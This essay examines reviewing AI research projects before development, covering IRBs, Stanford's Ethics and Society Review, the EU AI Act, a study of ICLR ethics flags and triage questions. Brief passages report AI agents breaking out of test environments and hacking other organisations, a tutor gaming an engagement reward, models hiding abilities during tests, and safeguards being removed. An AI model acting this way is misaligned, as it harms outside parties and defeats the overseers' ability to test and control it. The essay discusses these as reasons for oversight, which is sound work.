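# Reviewing AI research projects against goals and stakeholder values before development: how it is done and whether it slows beneficial work

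## What a pre-development review is and where it came from

Some universities, companies and funders ask AI researchers to explain, before they build a system, whom it could harm and what they will do about it. Six Stanford University faculty members from computer science, education and psychology went through such a review when they sought a large grant for a new generation of AI tutoring systems, which they planned to try out online and in schools. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues report in *ESR* (2021) that the reviewers asked what in the design would make the tutor more useful for helping teachers than for replacing them, and which learners the data would represent and how the team would recruit them. The reviewers also asked how the team would keep the system from neglecting struggling students. A tutor rewarded for long-term engagement could maximize its reward by concentrating on learners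 who were likely to stay anyway, at the expense of groups with high dropout rates, often poorer students.

In response, the team promised to design the tutor assuming that a teacher would be in the room with the student, to test whether it worked for diverse groups of learners, and to consult experts on educational equity throughout. The panel approved the proposal.

A pre-development review assesses how well a planned AI project fits its own goals and its stakeholders' values, before the team settles on its data, model and evaluation. A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the system. Students and teachers who use the tutor are direct stakeholders, while a teacher who never uses it but loses a job because a school bought it is an indirect one. The questions about jobs and data concerned these people's values. The question about engagement was at least as much about goals, since a tutor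 can meet its training target without serving the purpose the team built it for.

Other checks come later in a project. A safety test before release measures how a finished system behaves. An audit after release looks for harm in a system that people already use. Bernstein and colleagues cite one that found gender-recognition software less accurate for women and for people with darker skin, and least accurate for women with darker skin. Conferences such as NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, review the ethics of finished papers when researchers submit them, but by then the researchers have collected the data and spent the money. A pre-development review happens while they can still easily change their plans, though the panel has no system to measure and must judge a forecast instead.

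### Institutional review boards and what they leave out

The practice of reviewing research before it starts comes from medicine. In the US, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve research on human subjects before it begins. Elsewhere, such a committee is usually called a research ethics committee. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, traced the earliest such committees to the US National Institutes of Health before the Second World War and counted 11,913 IRBs in September 2019. Scandals drove much of the growth, including the Tuskegee study, in which researchers followed syphilis in Black men for 40 years with no safeguards for the men and no outside evaluation.

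In 1974 the National Research Act created a commission to work out the principles that should govern research on people, and in 1979 the commission published the Belmont Report. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) hosts the text under the title *Read the Belmont Report*. It names three principles:

- Respect for persons: researchers should treat people as able to decide for themselves, and protect those who are less able to. In practice this means informed consent.
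- Beneficence: researchers should do no harm, and should make the possible benefits as large and the possible harms as small as they can.
- Justice: the benefits and burdens of research should fall fairly, which bears above all on whom researchers pick as subjects.

These principles were not enforceable. The Common Rule, a 1991 federal regulation, gave the boards legal force. Under the current version, in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), an IRB can approve a study, require changes or refuse it, and covered research may not start without approval. The board can also stop a study already under way by suspending or ending its approval. A board that refuses a study must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. Each board needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns lie outside science and one with no other tie to the institution.

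Under the same regulation, a board weighing risks against benefits should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. A board may therefore count the importance of the expected knowledge in a study's favour, but it may not count the harm that somebody could later do with that knowledge. The Belmont Report held that society at large should recognise the longer-term risks of new knowledge as well as the benefits, but the Common Rule did not give that job to the boards.

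David Magnus, a Stanford bioethicist, gave an example in Stanford's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*. A team developing wearable robots had thought carefully about every risk to the people who would try the devices in the laboratory, but had not considered the privacy problems that would arise once people wore them in everyday life.

Much AI research never goes through IRB review, for several reasons. The Common Rule covers research that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates, so research that a company pays for itself is often outside it. The rule defines a human subject as a living individual about whom the researcher obtains information, either through contact with the person or from identifiable private records. Bernstein and colleagues report that when the topic is an algorithm, boards such as Stanford's conclude that the research is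 not about a human subject. Later use of identifiable information is also exempt when the information is publicly available, which includes much of what AI researchers gather from the web.

In *Human Participants in AI Research* (2023), McKee, a researcher at Google DeepMind, used a language model to analyze papers from two major AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, between 2021 and 2023. Only about 9% had collected original data from people, and only about 26% of those reported an independent ethics review (54% at NeurIPS and 10% at AAAI). The count is exploratory, and some studies may have had a review that their papers didn't mention.

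Institutional review boards (IRBs) have some room to consider people other than a study's subjects. In *The protection of non-subjects from research harm*, SACHRP, an HHS advisory committee, recommended that IRBs try to reduce the risks a study creates for living people who are not its subjects. The committee acknowledged worries about overreach and "mission creep" but did not think they justified ignoring such risks. The recommendation would help a bystander whom an experimental robot might hit, but not obviously an employee whose boss, years later, buys a monitoring product based on the research, because that harm comes from applying the findings.

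### The proposals to fill the gap

One response was value sensitive design (VSD), a method engineers use to identify stakeholders' values and build them into a technology from the start. The design team carries it out, and by itself it gives nobody outside the team a say in whether the work goes ahead. The proposals that follow all add an outside reviewer.

Microsoft Research set up an ethics review programme in 2013. Bernstein and colleagues, who drew on the programme for their own design, say that its reviewers take an anthropological perspective and consider effects on communities and societies as well as on individuals. Under this approach, far more projects need review than an IRB would take on. They note that few research organisations take such a broad view.

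By 2019 many writers had called for AI review boards, but Jordan complained that hardly any had said how to build one. Jordan compared the committees that US research institutions already run for human subjects, laboratory animals and biosafety, and chose the biosafety committee as the best model because it deals with the most uncertain science. Biosafety committees date back to the mid-1970s, when biologists voluntarily halted work with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) until they had worked out how to control the risks. The committees sort experiments by hazard. For some low-hazard work, a laboratory need only notify the committee as it starts, while giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors rely on can require approval from the director of the National Institutes of Health.

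Jordan's AI committee would likewise sort projects into four risk groups. The lowest would include game software that predicts how a player will perform and adjusts the game to match. A federal committee would handle the riskiest cases. The AI committee would assess only how likely a specific project is to do harm, and what kind. It would not judge whether the technology was feasible, criticise the research methods or rule on the value of AI research in general.

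It seems hard to keep questions of method out of a review. Stanford's panel members discussed when a flaw in method becomes an ethical matter. Sociologists in particular treat it as one, because bad methods produce false conclusions that then shape policy. Methods are even harder to exclude when the review also covers fit with goals. The panel's question about the tutor's training target, for example, was about method.

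The tutoring team faced Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which began in 2020. The ESR started with an email from Debra Satz, a Stanford dean, about a rejected grant application that Bernstein was also working on. Satz remarked that IRBs look at risks to human subjects but not at risks to human society. The founders needed a way to make colleagues take part. Most AI research at Stanford went ahead without IRB review, but the researchers still wanted funding, so the founders chose a rule that researchers must complete the ESR before the funder releases certain grants.

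Two proposals from 2026 start from the older boards but recommend different changes. Eto, Miller and Lifson (2026), writing about AI in healthcare, think that traditional IRBs are struggling to keep pace, which causes delays and leaves gaps in risk assessment. Their modest remedy is to match oversight to a project's maturity and its potential effect on people.

*A Review-Based Regulatory Framework for AI*, by Antonio Llopis, Gregory Prastacos and Nicholas Vonortas, proposes something much larger. The paper appears with its abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Llopis, Prastacos & Vonortas on Review Boards for AI* (2026). It starts from the difficulty of listing in advance the risks of a technology that keeps changing. They argue that twentieth-century medicine and drug research faced the same problem and solved it by letting expert boards apply broad principles case by case and build up precedent.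 That system could accommodate CRISPR gene editing, which nobody had foreseen when the system was set up. For AI, they would keep the risk tiers of the EU's AI Act but assign systems to them based on the boards' accumulated decisions instead of a fixed list.

Their other change adds an "object of research" alongside the human subject. This category is meant to extend the boards' ethical protection to the communities that an AI system affects, including its direct users, third parties on whom it acts, and whole populations when its use is widespread. They argue that without it, the principles of respect, beneficence and justice do not cover the people AI affects. The category would include the employee in the monitoring product example, whom an IRB would overlook.

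I would not take the success of the older boards for granted, and neither did Jordan, who borrowed from IRBs but called them the most maligned of the existing committees. Boards can also follow precedent only if they can read one another's decisions. Jordan proposed a public database of AI research projects, modelled on the registries for clinical trials, which would supply part of that record. Developers might object that the database would expose trade secrets, but Jordan replied that drug companies register their trials and have found ways to protect theirs.

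### What the law requires at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act does not require a team to get permission before it begins AI research. Article 2(8), in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts research, testing and development until someone places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) also exempts systems and models whose sole purpose is scientific research and development. According to a recital available at artificialintelligenceact.eu, this is because the law should respect freedom of science and not undermine research. Other EU law still applies, including data protection law where a project uses personal data.

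The Act's own duties apply later. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, the provider of a high-risk system must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment, before selling it or putting it into service. Public authorities that deploy such a system must assess its effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. High-risk uses include steering the learning process in education, so a product like the Stanford tutor could well qualify. Its makers would then have to complete the conformity assessment before selling it, but the Act would not have required anyone to ask about teachers' jobs when the project was still a grant application.

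Testing a high-risk system in real-world conditions comes closest to needing advance permission. The developer must submit a plan to a national authority, and if the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved. By then, a system already exists. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed delaying them because the technical standards were late.

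The scope of the research exemption is now in dispute. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at the developers OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act covers such cases, since both incidents happened during tests, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt. A win for the Commission would matter a great deal to the labs, but it would concern how they assess risk during their work and would not by itself require them to have a project approved before it starts.

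In the United States, whether research must undergo ethics review depends on whether it involves human subjects and on who funds or regulates it. *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* lists the cases where review is required: federally funded research, most research regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, and research whose sponsor or journal requires it. The Common Rule imposes no requirements on a project without human subjects, however large its likely effect on society.

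| Review | Where it applies | Force |
|---|---|---|
| IRB review | US human-subjects research with federal funding; most research under the Food and Drug Administration | Compulsory |
| Approval of a real-world test plan | High-risk AI systems in the EU | Compulsory once the high-risk rules apply |
| Conformity assessment | High-risk AI systems in the EU, before sale or first use | Compulsory once the high-risk rules apply |
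| ESR | Certain research grants at Stanford | Condition of funding |
| Ethics review at a sponsor's or journal's request | Research that the sponsor funds or the journal publishes | Condition of funding or publication |
| Microsoft Research ethics programme | The company's own research | Voluntary for the company |
| VSD and ethics checklists | Any team that chooses them | Voluntary |

None of the compulsory reviews in the table assesses a planned AI project's effects on society before work begins. That kind of review happens only if a funder or employer requires it or the team chooses to do it.

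### Safeguard or gatekeeping

People who favour pre-development review see it as a safeguard. Satz argues that some of the harm new technologies do is avoidable because it depends on design choices, which a team can change most easily before it has built anything. On this view, an outside panel is there to notice what the team has missed.

The opposite view is that the review is bureaucratic gatekeeping, and Bernstein expected colleagues to complain about red tape. On this view, a panel gains power over work whose effects nobody can yet know, researchers learn to write whatever statement will get them approved, and some useful projects are delayed while others never start.

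## Choosing when to review and which projects to send

A panel that reviews a plan can still get it changed easily, but it has to guess at the effects. In 1980 David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at the University of Aston in England, described the same problem for technology in general, which researchers call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society can control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, Collingridge thought, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

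The Stanford tutor's team could have changed the training target by revising a paragraph in its grant application. After schools had bought the product, the same change would have meant retraining the model and probably reworking the lessons built around it. But by then the team would have known whether the tutor neglected struggling students.

### What each side takes from the dilemma

People who want early review stress that projects become harder to change as they develop. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) goes further, arguing that when harms cascade from one system to another, even a well-informed late intervention may no longer work at all, while an early one based on poor information could have prevented the harm. Generative AI gives this some support, since many of its risks became apparent only when the systems were already in wide use, according to work cited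 in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026).

Sceptics argue that if nobody can foresee a project's effects, a panel that asks for changes is guessing, and wrong guesses do harm too. Soft Machines' *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* discusses a business that grew out of existing hardware and software. The originators of that technology probably never foresaw the business, and regulators dealt with it afterwards. The post also argues that failing to innovate is irresponsible. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book by Maas on global AI governance, finds examples of over-extension in early efforts to regulate cyberspace. It adds that AI, unlike space travel in its early days, mostly speeds up and changes activities that existing jurisdictions cover. If so, courts and regulators can handle much of the harm as it turns up.

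*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not consider the dilemma insurmountable, and Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work. Collingridge wanted decision-makers to keep several options open, move in small steps and prefer choices with a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves wrong. Where nobody knows that cost, they should prefer options with low fixed costs, so that they lose less if they change their minds.

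Early in a project, a review panel may not be able to tell whether a system will do harm, but it can usually tell how hard the harm would be to undo. A team can switch off an online service that offers its model, but it cannot take back the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) after publishing them. Even if the panel cannot predict misuse, it can ask the team to start with the online service.

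A panel can still foresee some problems. Collingridge thought that people could avoid big mistakes by learning from a class of similar decisions, even when they knew little about the technology itself. The Soft Machines post concedes that perhaps the originators should have seen the new business coming, since pornography, gambling and loan sharking tend to be the first sectors to exploit a new technology. Stanford's reviewers could worry about students with high dropout rates before the tutor was finished because they knew how a system behaves when its makers reward it for engagement.

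*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests two other options: keeping regulation flexible enough to follow the evidence, or studying early on which futures a technology might bring and which rules people would accept. A single project is easier to review flexibly than a whole technology, because a panel can look at the plan, let the work begin and look again a few months later.

### What happens when review comes late

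Conference ethics review shows what happens when reviewers wait for a finished paper. A reviewer can raise an ethics flag, which sends a submitted paper for ethical scrutiny. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examines whether authors change their research after a flag, once the reviewers who raised it have no more say.

They needed papers that authors had resubmitted after a rejection or withdrawal. They used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) because it publishes every submission and review, while NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference, release rejected papers only if the authors agree. From 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews between 2021 and 2026, they found 2,498 flagged papers, of which 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. The number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

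Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or list of coauthors before they resubmit it, so a search by title alone would have missed many resubmissions. The team searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for variants of each title, the authors' surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. It ranked the results by year of publication and by how closely the titles, authors and abstracts matched. The search produced 6,618 candidates, and the team kept the best 601. Team members then read each pair of papers themselves and confirmed 446 resubmissions.

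For each pair, they identified the reviewer's concern and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They classed changes to consent, data access, release or oversight as procedural, and changes to data, models, evaluations or experimental design as methodological. They called a revision "mainly rhetorical" if it changed only the claims or the discussion of limitations and harms.

| What changed after the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
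|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly rhetoric | 153 | 34.3% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Primarily procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Primarily methods | 5 | 1.1% |

In 370 of the 446 cases (83%), the authors either did not address the concern or mostly reworded the paper. In the other 76, they took steps such as removing identifiers from the data, adding safety evaluations, or obtaining consent or IRB review.

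To find out why, the team read the full review history of 25 papers. While reviewers could still raise their scores, authors often answered ethical criticism at length and made partial concessions, but they then left those concessions out of the next version. In most of these cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. Several authors treated the concern as a dispute about their field's conventions.

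The team also invited 25 researchers to an interview, and three accepted. One described the resubmission as "mostly similar", with an extra table and more metrics. Another agreed that several criticisms were fair but thought the main one was about presentation, and cut the disputed material from the paper. The third had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a "coin flip". Three interviews are too few to represent all 446 papers, but the accounts fit what the team found in the review histories.

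The 83% could make flags look less effective or more effective than they are. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see projects abandoned because of a flag, which may be where flags have the most effect. They also left out flagged papers that ICLR accepted. Some flags may have been mistaken, and some needed no response. The team classed six of the 25 histories as "pre-existing practices", which seems to mean that the researchers were already doing what the reviewer wanted. But the study has no comparison group of unflagged papers, so some of the 76 changes might have happened anyway.

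Even with those doubts, this is good evidence that late review rarely redirects research that continues. Late review can still lead a conference to reject a paper, as NeurIPS did once in 2021 on ethical grounds, but rejection only keeps the work out of that conference.

The study doesn't prove that early review works, because none of the authors studied had an early review. Nishi and colleagues recommend it, and propose that conferences require a short ethics submission before the main experiments from anyone who wants to submit the full paper later. That would help if authors ignore flags because changing a finished project takes too much work. It would help less if they ignore flags because they think the reviewer has misunderstood the project, since an early reviewer can misunderstand it too. An early panel also has no more influence over a project once it has approved it, so a team could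 then drop its promises, as the ICLR authors dropped their concessions. To address this last problem, the researchers mainly recommend requiring authors to disclose earlier flags, in confidence, to the next conference.

A conference could test the idea by asking a random half of its prospective authors for an early submission and comparing what the two halves then do.

### Where to attach the review

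An early review needs somebody who can withhold something the team wants, because at the start of a project there is no paper to reject or product to keep off the market.

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) ties review to grant money, so it reaches everyone who applies to the funder, including people who would never volunteer for an ethics review. It doesn't reach companies that pay for their own research, or professors who have money left over from another grant or can do the work with a laptop and a student.

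**Access to data.** Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) sets out a procedure for the National Medical Imaging Platform, a collection of scans that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) was then proposing. An impact assessment is a structured account of a system's likely benefits, harms and mitigations, and a team would have to complete one to get the scans:

1. The team spends three to five hours working through a template. It describes whom the system will affect and imagines the best and worst cases, both when the system works as intended and when it fails.
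2. The team sends the template to the platform's data access committee, which screens the applications.
3. Patients and members of the public discuss the project at a workshop, and an independent rapporteur reports to the committee.
4. The team revises its assessment in the light of the workshop.
5. The committee decides whether to release the data.
6. The NHS publishes the assessments of successful applicants.
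7. The team revisits the assessment after two years, or sooner if the project changes course.

This arrangement has the advantage of covering private firms as well as academics, since even a well-funded firm may have no scans. It misses anyone who already has the data, buys it elsewhere or collects it from the public web. The review can also come late, because teams can apply under the guide at any stage of development, including when they want to test a product they have already made. For those teams, the review is closer to a safety test before release. The platform was still a proposal when the guide appeared, though the NHS Transformation Directorate described a trial of the assessment with existing collections such as the National Covid-19 Chest Imaging Database.

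**Computing time.** Governments already review proposals before giving researchers free time on public supercomputers. One call from the NAIRR Pilot, a US programme, lists six criteria, including fit with the call's theme, feasibility of the method and the team's experience with advanced computing. None of the six concerns effects on society. EuroHPC JU, the body responsible for Europe's shared supercomputers, scores AI proposals on excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. A question about harm could fit under "impact". Afterwards, EuroHPC JU expects users of its AI Factories to acknowledge the resources in their publications, help with dissemination events and file a report.

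Adding a review here would be simple in principle, but it would have to be quick, since EuroHPC promises access within a month of the cut-off date and projects under the NAIRR call are meant to finish in six months. It would reach academics and small firms that cannot afford their own machines, but miss companies that can, including the developers of the largest models. It would also miss theoretical work that needs little computing, though that gap matters little.

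Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could require a review before approving an intern or a full-time post, much as a university does with a grant. This rule would cover privately funded work, and the review would happen early because managers usually ask for people before a project begins. It would miss any project that a team can carry out with its existing staff. The company would also be policing itself, and could waive the rule for a project it badly wanted.

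**A go/no-go decision.** *AI RMF Core* (2023) describes the central part of a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the part called Map, an organisation records what a system is for, who will use it, what losses or harm errors could cause, and how likely and how large each effect on people would be. The organisation should then be able to make an initial "go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. NIST also suggests looking for alternatives without AI that would give more trustworthy results. A panel that starts from a finished grant proposal may never consider those alternatives.

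Any organisation can use the framework, whoever funds its work. But it is voluntary, and the people who decide may be those who want the project. NIST is revising this version.

A university can cover much of its research by requiring review when researchers apply for grants or data. None of the outside gates apply to a private laboratory with its own money, data and machines, so review can happen only at the two gates the company controls.

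### Which projects to send

Triage means sorting projects by risk so that most get a light review and a few get a full one. A panel that fully reviewed every project would spend most of its time on work with little potential for harm.

Institutional review boards (IRBs) already decide which projects need full review. The Multi-Regional Clinical Trials (MRCT) Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) takes reviewers through seven questions. The first two screen out most projects that are not research or involve no human participants. For the rest, the reviewer considers what the AI is for, what is known about it and whether the team has analysed its risks, and asks for more information if the plan lacks detail. Depending on the answers, the project is exempted, receives an expedited review or, if it poses more than minimal risk, goes to the full board.

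The University of Washington has used a version since August 2025 for certain research by its medical school. It divides the development of a medical AI system into discovery (researchers explore data and algorithms), translation (they test the system's performance) and deployment (they try it in a clinical study). Discovery and translation usually get expedited review because they do not affect anyone's care. Deployment is more likely to go to the full board. The board reviews one stage at a time, and researchers must return for review before starting the next.

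A pre-development panel cannot copy these rules unchanged. If it used the MRCT Center's question about human participants, it would exempt many large training runs from review, even one whose product millions of people will use. Sorting by stage suits a board that protects the patients in a study, but it gives projects the lightest review at discovery. That is when the team chooses whose records to learn from and what the model should predict, which are the choices a pre-development review is meant to examine.

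A workable triage for such a panel could use five questions:

1. Will the team build, train or release a system, or use data about people?
2. Would the results make a particular harmful act noticeably easier?
3. Does the team intend the system to guide decisions about people's health, education, work, money or freedom?
4. Could the system harm people outside the team while the project is still running?
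5. If the plan turns out to be wrong, would it be slow or expensive to put right?

If the answers to questions 1 and 2 are both no, the project needs no review. A project with a yes to question 3, 4 or 5 goes to the full panel. All other projects get a light review, in which one person from outside the team reads a page about the project and clears it, asks for a small change or refers it to the full panel.

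| Question | Theory paper | Clinical decision tool | Large training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. System or personal data? | No | Yes, patient records | Yes |
| 2. Harmful act easier? | No | No | Possibly |
| 3. Decisions about people? | No | Yes, treatment | Often unknown at the start |
| 4. Harm during the project? | No | Once patients are involved | Yes, through theft or unsafe tests |
| 5. Hard to put right? | No | Yes, once hospitals rely on it | Yes, the money is gone and copies may spread |
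| **Result** | **No review** | **Full review** | **Full review** |

The theory paper in the table proves how much data a learning method needs. A theory paper that showed how to extract private records from a trained model would get a yes to question 2, and therefore at least a light review.

How the clinical tool should be reviewed depends on what the team intends. Researchers who are exploring old records for patterns, with no plan for a product, can have a light review. Researchers who intend to build a tool that advises doctors should go before the full panel before they choose their data, even though their work won't involve patients for years. This is stricter than the University of Washington's rule, and it will sometimes waste effort on tools that never work. A panel could limit the waste by first asking only about choices that are hard to reverse and leaving the rest until the tool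 is close to use with patients, when an IRB will review it anyway.

The training run gets a full review even though its uses are uncertain. An institution would have to decide for itself how much computing power makes a run "large".

Teams have a reason to answer no, so somebody outside the team should check a sample of the answers. A missing answer should lead to a request for information, as in the MRCT Center's scheme. Projects also change, so a team that began with old records and now wants to build a product should go through the questions again. Nobody has tested this set of questions, so an institution would do well to try it on last year's projects first and see how many fall into each group.

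### Regulating frontier models before development

Reviews tied to grants and public computers don't reach the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Some people therefore want governments to step in before training begins. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, by David Janků of the Centre for Future Generations, argues that testing a finished model is necessary but not enough.

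Testers can miss what a model does in real use. People got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite thorough testing. Others can also change a model after the tests. Janků cites researchers who removed a model's safeguards with a few training examples, and doing so could cost as little as $200. A sufficiently advanced model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. An agent that goes on learning after release may change so much that the original tests no longer apply. Competition also tempts developers to neglect safety. Before a fatal crash in 2018, Uber engineers had disabled a self-driving car's emergency brake because they worried it would make the car look overcautious next to its rivals.

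Janków's remaining argument is about models that nobody plans to release. A company may discover that a model is dangerous only after training it, and by then someone could steal it or release it by accident, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

Janků wants governments to define which systems are too risky to develop at all and to require safety guarantees before development starts. Countries should also cooperate so that competition does not push developers to evade the rules.

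The arguments about testing only partly support review before training. If experts cannot find a dangerous ability in a finished model, a panel that has only the plan is even less likely to find it. Poor tests are also as much a reason for slower release and closer monitoring as for early review. The argument from theft and accidents is stronger, because a check at release comes too late to prevent either. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) showed that harm can occur during research itself, though it was minimal in those cases.

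A red line is hard to enforce before development if a regulator cannot check it against the developer's plan. A plan can show how much computing power the developer will use, how it will protect the weights and whether the model will have internet access during tests, but it cannot reliably show which abilities the model will acquire. A regulator can therefore require precautions, but a developer can hardly guarantee that a model will lack an ability nobody knows how to predict. Janků mentions long-term planning agents as one possible category to regulate, but gives no threshold of computing power above which the rules would apply.

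Collingridge thought that society should avoid decisions it cannot take in small steps, which points to a less drastic approach. Genus and Stirling list the features he associated with inflexible technologies: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A large training run has most of them. For a frontier model, taking small steps could mean approving a modest run, testing the result and only then approving a bigger one. Developers would object to the waiting, and an ability could still appear suddenly between steps. Somebody would also need the power to refuse the next step, which at a privately funded laboratory means either its own management or a government with a new law.

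## Checking that the planned system fits the project's goals

Every review panel needs to know whether the planned system would achieve the project's goal. A school may want to help its students stay in school, but a team can't train a model on that goal directly. The team has to choose something measurable for the model to predict, such as whether a student will graduate on time. Researchers call translating a goal into a prediction task "problem formulation," and they call the quantity to be predicted the "target variable." When nobody has measured what the team cares about, the team uses a proxy, a substitute that has been recorded.

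At this point, what the model predicts may come to differ from the project's goal. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of an employer who wants personable sales staff. Because personability is hard to define, the employer instead selects applicants with high predicted sales figures. The resulting model finds people who are likely to sell a lot, whether or not they are pleasant to deal with.

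A bad proxy can also get past later tests. Arrest records, for example, are a racially biased measure of crime, and a model trained to predict arrests will learn that bias. The test data usually contain arrests too, so the model can score well while being wrong about crime. A panel reviewing the plan can notice the problem before anyone trains the model.

### From keeping students in school to a risk score

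Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Such systems are meant to raise graduation rates by showing schools which students need help.

The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) describes how schools received a list of their students twice a year, with each name marked green, yellow or red for low, moderate or high risk of dropping out. However, the algorithm's target variable was on-time graduation, so a student who took an extra year to graduate counted as a failure despite having stayed in school.

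A larger misfit is that a team would naturally judge success by how accurately the model predicts. Suppose that 20 of a school's 100 students will not graduate on time unless somebody helps them. The model marks 20 students red and is right about 16. If the school does nothing with the list, 20 students fail to graduate on time. If the school tutors the students marked red and 8 of the 16 then graduate on time, only 12 fail to. But only 8 of the 20 red marks then come true, so the model looks half as accurate, and a team that judged the project by accuracy would rate it higher if the school had done nothing.

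*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that predicting a student's performance does not improve it unless somebody acts, for example by providing tutoring or financial support. Wisconsin's department maintained that its predictions could lead to such action, but it gave schools no guidelines on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, say that much remains unknown about how well early warning systems work, despite heavy investment in them.

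*Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that early warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. It also points out that these systems do not need machine learning, since a school could flag any student whose grades fall below a certain level. A machine learning model may find patterns that school leaders have missed, but the project team should have to show that it does.

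A success criterion closer to the goal would therefore be based on comparing two groups of similar schools. Both would offer the same tutoring, but one group would choose students with the model and the other with the grade rule. If more students graduate in the group using the model, the model has helped.

### The questions to answer before building

*Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks* (Mohammad, 2021) proposes that researchers write an "ethics sheet" for each kind of task, such as recognising emotions, for others to read before they build anything. The sheet would cover why anyone should automate the task, whether the science supports it and how to judge success. One sheet can serve many projects, which helps small teams that have no time to read the literature. *The Only Way is Ethics* (Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) recommends these sheets at the start of work with large language models,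 partly so that teams can consider whether to undertake a task at all.

A sheet can also expose a poor formulation. For emotion recognition, Mohammad distinguishes inferring the emotion a speaker is trying to convey from determining the speaker's mental state. The second is especially problematic because of doubts about privacy and reliability.

Two more recent sets of questions deal with individual projects. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) have outside assessors ask what problem a system solves, for whom, and how much better than the current arrangement it must be for anyone to use it. They also expect the team to have explored alternatives without AI. In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) include a question about how well a model must perform for its benefits to outweigh its risks.

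A panel could reduce all this to six questions. The answers below are for an imaginary dropout warning system.

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What problem does the project solve? | Some students leave school because nobody offers them help in time. |
| For whom? | Students, through the counsellors who would use the list. |
| Why use AI? | Counsellors cannot follow every student closely, and a model may notice patterns they miss. |
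| What simpler or non-AI alternatives exist? | A warning when grades or attendance fall below a set level, or more counsellors. |
| What would count as success? | More students graduate than in similar schools that offer the same help using the grade rule. |
| What result would stop the project? | Schools have no money for extra help, or the model does no better than the grade rule on past records. |

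If a team answers the first question with "we need to predict who will drop out", it has described its solution rather than the problem. The panel should ask what the school would do with the prediction.

The team can test a proposed target before it builds the full system. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) suggests checking whether the target predicts other outcomes related to the goal. For the dropout system, the team could use old records to see how many late graduates went on to college or steady work. If many did, on-time graduation is a poor target.

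Few guides include the last question in the table early enough. Kim and colleagues' interviewers ask leaders what would cause them to shut a system down, but they ask it about deployment and monitoring. Teams should answer it before they start, when they have spent little and have less reason to change their threshold for stopping. They should also justify their use of AI at this stage. In *Impact Matters!*, Züger, State and Winter (2026) want projects to explain publicly why they use AI and why it outperforms the alternatives, but their method audits systems that already exist.

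Sometimes the right decision is not to build the system. Mohammad mentions this option, but Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, found that very few responsible-AI tools present it as acceptable. A form that covers only how the team will reduce each risk is based on the assumption that the project will go ahead. Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations also record the conditions for reopening a dropped project. That seems sensible, because a good idea may fail for lack of data or staff that become available a year later, and rejecting it permanently would lose its benefits.

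### Two trials of early questions

Jung and colleagues tested whether practitioners could sort good ideas from bad ones before anybody built them. They recruited 15 people who worked on AI products, including designers, data scientists and business strategists, and divided them into four teams. In a 90-minute online workshop, each team played the staff of a fictional education company and judged six ideas.

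For each idea, participants first read a one-page card listing who would pay for the system, who would use it, who else it would affect and what data it needed. They then worked alone through 15 questions about whether people would want the system and whether the company could build and afford it. Finally, the team discussed the ratings and placed each idea on a chart of risk against benefit.

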